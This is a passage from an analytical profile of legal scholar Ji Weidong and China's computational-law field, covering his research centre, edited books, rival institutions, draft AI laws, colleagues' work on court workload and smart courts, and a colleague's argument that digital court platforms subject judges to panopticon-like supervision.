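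A branch like this could help reduce the ignorance of technology that Zuo complained of among legal scholars. It held its first annual conference in Chengdu in November 2022. Jiang Cong, a doctoral student at Peking University, reports having presented work there. Jiang has also published a study of whether programs that predict criminal charges learn any legal theory, a question that requires both legal and programming expertise. One student's work doesn't show how common such research is in the branch.

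The branch held its fifth annual conference in Hangzhou on 8 November 2026, on the "two-sidedness" of computational law in the age of large models. Unlike most law conferences, it brought together judges who use court software and companies that might sell it to them. Legal Daily's *CCF计算法学分会第五届学术年会暨“大模型时代计算法学研究的双面性”学术研讨会在杭顺利举办* (2026) lists participants from the Supreme People's Court and several lower courts, at least seven universities including Ji's, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

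The article does not mention Ji, but he may well have attended, since it names only two people, both from the host, Zhejiang University. It does suggest that the branch can run a large meeting without relying on its chairman's university, whereas the special issue did rely on it.

Tsinghua University was earlier in computational law too, having scheduled its fourth forum on the subject for September 2021, a month before the branch's planned founding. Ji therefore leads one important organisation in a field that others had already been promoting for about three years. *论计算法学的全球发展趋势* ("On the Global Development Trend of Computational Law", 2024), a statistical survey of about twenty years of research, finds that Chinese scholars disagree about the field's scope and how it should develop, and that the different kinds of research may diverge. The field still had no common agenda by 2024, though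 the branch could help to set one.

### The United Nations University and the edited books

Ji's profile also lists him as co-chair of the board of the Global AI Network at the United Nations University, the UN's research and postgraduate teaching body, which is based in Tokyo. The profile gives no duties or dates for the post, and nothing else on record makes clear what he does there. The post shows that people outside China consider Ji a suitable representative of the subject, but it is little evidence of his influence on scholars inside China.

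Ji edited three books on AI and law. Sanlian press in Shanghai published *AI时代的法制变迁* (Legal Changes in the AI Era) in 2020, the same year as the centre and the special issue. The Commercial Press in Beijing published the other two in 2024: *计算法学与数据伦理* (Computational Law and Data Ethics) and *智网中的信息与法律推理*, whose English title is *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT*. "AIoT" means AI combined with everyday internet-connected devices.

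The profile lists Ji's role in all three as 编著, a term that usually means the editor also wrote part of the book. It names no contributors and does not show whether the books belong to a series. No reviews have turned up either, so it is hard to judge how much the books matter. If most of the chapters are by Ji's own group, the books are mainly a record of that group's work, as the special issue partly was. If he recruited authors from many universities, the books would be good evidence that he can set an agenda for others.

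In 2023 Ji also edited *法社会学* (Sociology of Law) for Higher Education Press, a major publisher of university textbooks. If it is a textbook, it may reach more students than the three AI books combined.

### Other centres and the draft AI laws

Ji's centre has competitors in Shanghai, including at his own university. Shou Bu directs a separate Cyberspace Governance Research Center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which set up a discussion series called the Qiyou Forum. More than 60 people from various universities attended the forum's February 2024 session on generative AI and law, according to Beijing Normal University's *Summary of the 24th Online Conference of the Qiyou Forum* (2024).

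In 2022 the city's education commission backed a Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance. It chose Tongji University to lead the center, although Shanghai Jiao Tong University already had Ji's two-year-old centre. Tongji's *Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance is Officially Established* (2022) lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University among the participants, together with Fudan University and Alibaba. The new center's work includes legal and ethical research on AI, which overlaps heavily with the work of Ji's centre.

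Tongji also held its fifth symposium on AI and law on 6 June 2026, on whether AI agents need special legislation. Ji called for such legislation the same month. The detailed speaker list in Fudan University's *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026) includes Li Xueyao and Lin Huanmin from Ji's law school, but not Ji. Zhou Hanhua of Tongji warned against the illusion that legislation can guard against extreme risks, and Wang Linghao of Zhejiang University wanted lawmakers to resist the impulse to legislate. Huang Daoli, of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, was closer to Ji's position and discussed how a dedicated law on agents could fit with existing law.

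The centres in Beijing seem closer to government. Officials from the national legislature's law commission and the internet regulator attended the launch of Peking University's Center for Digital Law, while everyone Shanghai Jiao Tong University named at its own unveiling worked for the university. China University of Political Science and Law runs a data law laboratory with Ministry of Education status. Legal Daily's *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图* (2026) reports that at an October 2026 symposium with speakers from ten countries, the laboratory released two software products, one for studying the rules of online platforms and one for reviewing fair competition.

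Scholars can try to influence the law most directly by drafting it. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plan for the year, and two groups of academics wrote drafts. *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024) discusses both. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the first, the *Model AI Law*. It would require a licence for activities on a "negative list", while providers of other AI services would only have to register them, once they had enough users. China University of Political Science and Law wrote the second with six other universities. This draft puts heavier duties on "critical" AI, which includes the most capable foundation models and systems with a major effect on people's lives or freedom.

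Neither Ji nor Shanghai Jiao Tong University appears among the eight contributors to the discussion or in what they write about the drafts. The contributors don't name all seven universities or everyone who helped, so someone from his centre could have played a small role. Their apparent absence is surprising because the centre was supposed to produce a Chinese plan for governing AI, and the seven-university draft deals specifically with AI in the courts, the subject on which Ji has written most.

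## Doctoral students and younger scholars around him

The note of thanks in Ji's 2019 article on legal argumentation is the firmest evidence of his ties to younger scholars working on AI. Ji thanks four doctoral students for their comments: Xiao Mengli (肖梦黎), Lin Haozhou (林浩舟), Chen Zhaoxin (陈肇新) and Xu Tianxi (许天熙). He thanks a fifth, Yi Junlin (衣俊霖), for help with the references and the computer science. Qin Yulin, a visiting professor at the law school, also commented on the draft.

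Ji doesn't say that he supervised anyone on this list, and professors also get comments from their colleagues' students. A Chinese doctoral thesis normally names the supervisor at the front, which would be much better evidence. The note is evidence only that the first four read one draft, not that they agreed with Ji or went on to write about AI themselves.

Yi played a different part, commenting on Ji's article, which moves from theories of legal reasoning to matrices and network scores. A sociologist of law needs help from someone with technical knowledge to write about these subjects. If Yi's comments changed the article, then the student also influenced the professor.

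### Measuring judges' workload

In 2020 Yi was second author on the paper about judges' workload in the special issue Ji edited. Yang Li, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was first author, and Peng Hui was third. Ji did not co-write the paper, so it is better evidence that Yi worked with Yang than that Yi was developing Ji's ideas.

The paper deals with how many judges each Chinese court should have, a practical question at a time when caseloads were growing every year and courts were reforming their staffing. Counting cases is a poor guide because some are much harder than others. Courts in different places also have very different budgets and numbers of posts. According to Ji's editorial, the three authors investigated what local courts did in practice and analysed the Supreme People's Court's standards for measuring work. They then proposed a model that uses court data to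 calculate the weight of cases and the workload of judges, especially the average annual workload.

Suppose a simple loan dispute has a weight of 1 and a dispute over a building contract has a weight of 5, because it takes five times as much work. One judge closes 200 loan disputes in a year and another closes 60 building disputes. The first judge closed more than three times as many cases, but the second did more work, with 300 weighted units compared to 200. If the court expects 12,000 units next year and a judge can reasonably handle 250, it needs 48 judges.

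The hard part of the calculation is choosing the weights. If a court bases them on the time judges spent on past cases, and those judges were rushing because they had too many, the rushed pace becomes the standard. If it bases them on the number of hearings, a judge can look busier by holding more hearings. A judge who spends a week on an unusual argument may also get no more credit than one who rejects it in a paragraph. Any weighting scheme faces these problems, and they matter more if the court also uses the weights to rank its judges.

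None of this conflicts with Ji's case against software that drafts judgments, since a workload model sets the number of judges to appoint, and the judges still decide the cases. But it doesn't develop his ideas about procedure or argumentation. Its subject is court management, on which Ji's articles contain little beyond complaints about caseloads and bad data.

### What the colleagues brought

The established scholars around Ji were his colleagues, not his students, and at least two of them had done relevant work before he wrote about AI.

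Zheng Ge, a law professor, translated *The Morality of Law* by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller into Chinese in 2005, three years before Ji moved to Shanghai. Fuller argued that a legal system has to meet eight requirements, including that its rules be public, clear and possible to obey, and that the government follow them too. Ji drew on his colleague's work in 2019, when he cited the translation and used the eight requirements as the basis for his own scheme of procedural values.

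Zheng's distinction between the law of algorithms and the algorithm of law is useful for sorting the group's research, including Ji's. Ji's 2026 call for legislation on AI agents belongs to the law of algorithms because it concerns how law should control a technology. His catalogue of legal topics belongs to the algorithm of law because it concerns how a computer could represent legal reasoning. A scholar can be good at one of these subjects and know little about the other.

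Zheng's paper in the special issue reaches a different conclusion about smart courts from Ji's. By Ji's account, Zheng found that other countries were using information technology mainly to settle disputes outside the courts, while China was using it to strengthen the courts themselves. Algorithms make judges apply the law more rigidly and uniformly, and they give past cases more binding force. They also make it easier for those at the top of the court system to control trials through case assignment, performance appraisal and judicial accountability rules. Zheng concludes that the technology reinforces the existing hierarchy in Chinese courts.

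Ji mainly fears that judges will lose power to programmers and technology companies outside the court, while Zheng mainly fears that they will lose it to their superiors inside. Both could happen at once if a company writes the software and a court president uses it to check on judges. The remedies differ, however, because a law stating that only judges may decide cases would help against the company but do little about a superior who controls a judge's appraisal.

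Cheng Jinhua, the law school's deputy dean in 2020, edited a volume of the series *法律和社会科学* (Law and Social Sciences) with Hou Meng in 2016, two years before Ji's first article on AI. The volume included an article by Lu Lu on data, technology and management in the computerisation of Chinese courts. At the centre's launch, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Cheng said that legal doctrine had given lawyers a view of the legal system from the inside a century ago, and that they now needed a view from outside. Ji would presumably agree, since sociologists of law have long studied the legal system from outside.

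Yang Li was among the first to support Ji's plan for a symposium in Oñati, and brought research on how courts allocate work. Jin Yaohui brought engineering expertise. Jin said at the launch that he had been working closely with the law school's scholars in recent years, so their collaboration began before the centre opened. In their paper, Jin and Hao He (not the law professor He Yuan) start from speech recognition, text processing and image classification in some local courts, and try to connect the facts of a case, the conditions for a penalty and the reasons for the judgment in a consistent logic. Ji needed colleagues like this because he could not himself build the kind of accountable court program he could describe.

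He Yuan spoke more generally at the launch, calling research across the arts and sciences an inevitable trend and hoping that the centre would become a leading academic platform. These remarks give little indication of what He Yuan added to the group's research.

### Judges under constant watch

In a more recent article, *被敞视的法官* (roughly, "Judges in Full View"), Fan Chuanming (2024), an associate professor at KoGuan, argues that digital courts expose judges to constant supervision. The subject is close enough to Ji's that one might expect Fan to discuss him, so the article offers a way to check whether Ji's work has become a starting point for research at the law school.

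Court leaders used to supervise judges mainly by approving some rulings before judges issued them and by reviewing finished cases when appraising judges' work. In between, the judge worked largely out of sight, because few people could enter the room or read the paper file. Now judges and supervisors use the same online platform. The supervisor can open a case at any stage, and the system records what the judge does. Fan gives the example of a Shanghai system that checks for visible deviations at 23 points and runs further analyses to find hidden ones. A court in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, uses 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue warnings.

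Fan compares this arrangement to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard in a central tower could see every prisoner without being seen. The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that prisoners in such a building would control themselves, since they could never be sure that nobody was watching. A court supervisor likewise doesn't have to look at every case. The software can raise an alert only when a judge departs from the preset standard, and judges who know this will be careful to follow it.

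Suppose a judge has a case that looks like a hundred earlier ones but differs in a way that ought to change the result. The court's software compares the draft judgment with a model based on similar cases and alerts the judge's superiors if the two are far apart. The judge's bonus, promotion and even continued place among the court's judges depend partly on appraisals. Following the usual result is quicker and safer, so Fan expects a judge who weighs the advantages and disadvantages to use less discretion, close more cases and do better in the appraisal.

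This makes judgments more uniform, but for a bad reason. Fan relies on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should work out the purpose behind a rule and apply the same principles from case to case, which can mean either following earlier judgments or departing from them. A judge who copies the usual result to avoid a warning hasn't asked whether the principle applies. Fan says digital supervision strengthens judges' responsibility in one sense, because it catches more deviations, but weakens it in another, because judges have less reason to think for themselves.

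The argument shows how software can influence a judgment without drafting any of it, filling a gap in Ji's account. It is weaker on whether judges behave this way, because Fan draws on policy documents, courts' descriptions of their own systems and other scholars' work, and reports no interviews with judges. Zuo Weimin's finding that some judges ignored their case-search tools is a reason for caution, although a search tool is much easier to ignore than the platform on which the court manages all its cases.

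Fan also mentions the increasingly complex calculation of case weights as one of the pressures in judges' appraisals. Yang, Yi and Peng wanted to weight cases so that courts would have enough judges. But courts can also use the weights to compare judges with one another, so a tool meant to relieve overworked judges may add to the pressure on them. The two pieces of research come from the same university and are in tension, but Fan does not discuss the other paper.

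### Is there a KoGuan school?

None of the 70 notes in Fan's article cites Ji or Zheng. Fan writes that few academic works had considered digital justice from the standpoint of supervising trials, though Zheng, at the same law school, had published four years earlier on how smart courts strengthen hierarchy. Fan may have left out Zheng's paper because it was in English, but language can't explain the absence of Ji, whose main articles on courts and AI appeared in well-known Chinese journals. The notes' only link to Ji's circle is the 2016 volume that Cheng co-edited, which is older than Ji's work on AI.

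Fan seems to have come to digital courts differently, through an interest in how far judges should be liable for their decisions. The notes include Fan's 2018 article on that question, and the article on digital courts continues this work.

Fan and Ji also disagree on theory, though neither addresses the other. Ji treats Dworkin as an example of the belief that the legal system is complete and that a judge can find the best answer within it. Ji wants to add argument among the parties, which keeps the law open to new claims. Fan's ideal judge is the kind of interpreter Ji finds insufficient. The parties have a smaller role in Fan's article, mostly as more people watching the judge. In an online hearing the judge no longer sits above them, and they can ask the court to check the recording if they think the judge broke the rules. Fan counts this among the pressures on judges. A proceduralist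 should view it more favorably, because the recording gives the losing side another way to contest what happened.

One article is a small sample, and other scholars at KoGuan may well cite Ji. But the rest of the evidence doesn't suggest a school of thought either. The members of Ji's group share an interest in how software affects Chinese courts, but much of the field had the same interest. Song and Zhao find that the first stage of Chinese research on digital law concentrated on smart justice and smart courts. A law school with no connection to Ji could therefore have produced papers on the same subject in 2020.

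They also do not share a method. Ji builds a theory of legal argument, Yang and Yi measure work, Jin designs software, and Zheng studies how technology changes the structure of the courts. This variety helps a research centre, and Ji deserves credit for bringing such different people together. But it makes it hard to say what a student would have to accept to belong to a KoGuan school. The view that AI should assist judges and not replace them is too common in China to define one.

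Ji has more distinctive ideas that younger scholars could take up, such as his protocol for exchanges between the parties or his catalogue of legal topics. An article that tested either one on real cases would be better evidence of his intellectual influence than another article warning about robot judges, even if the test showed that the idea was useless.
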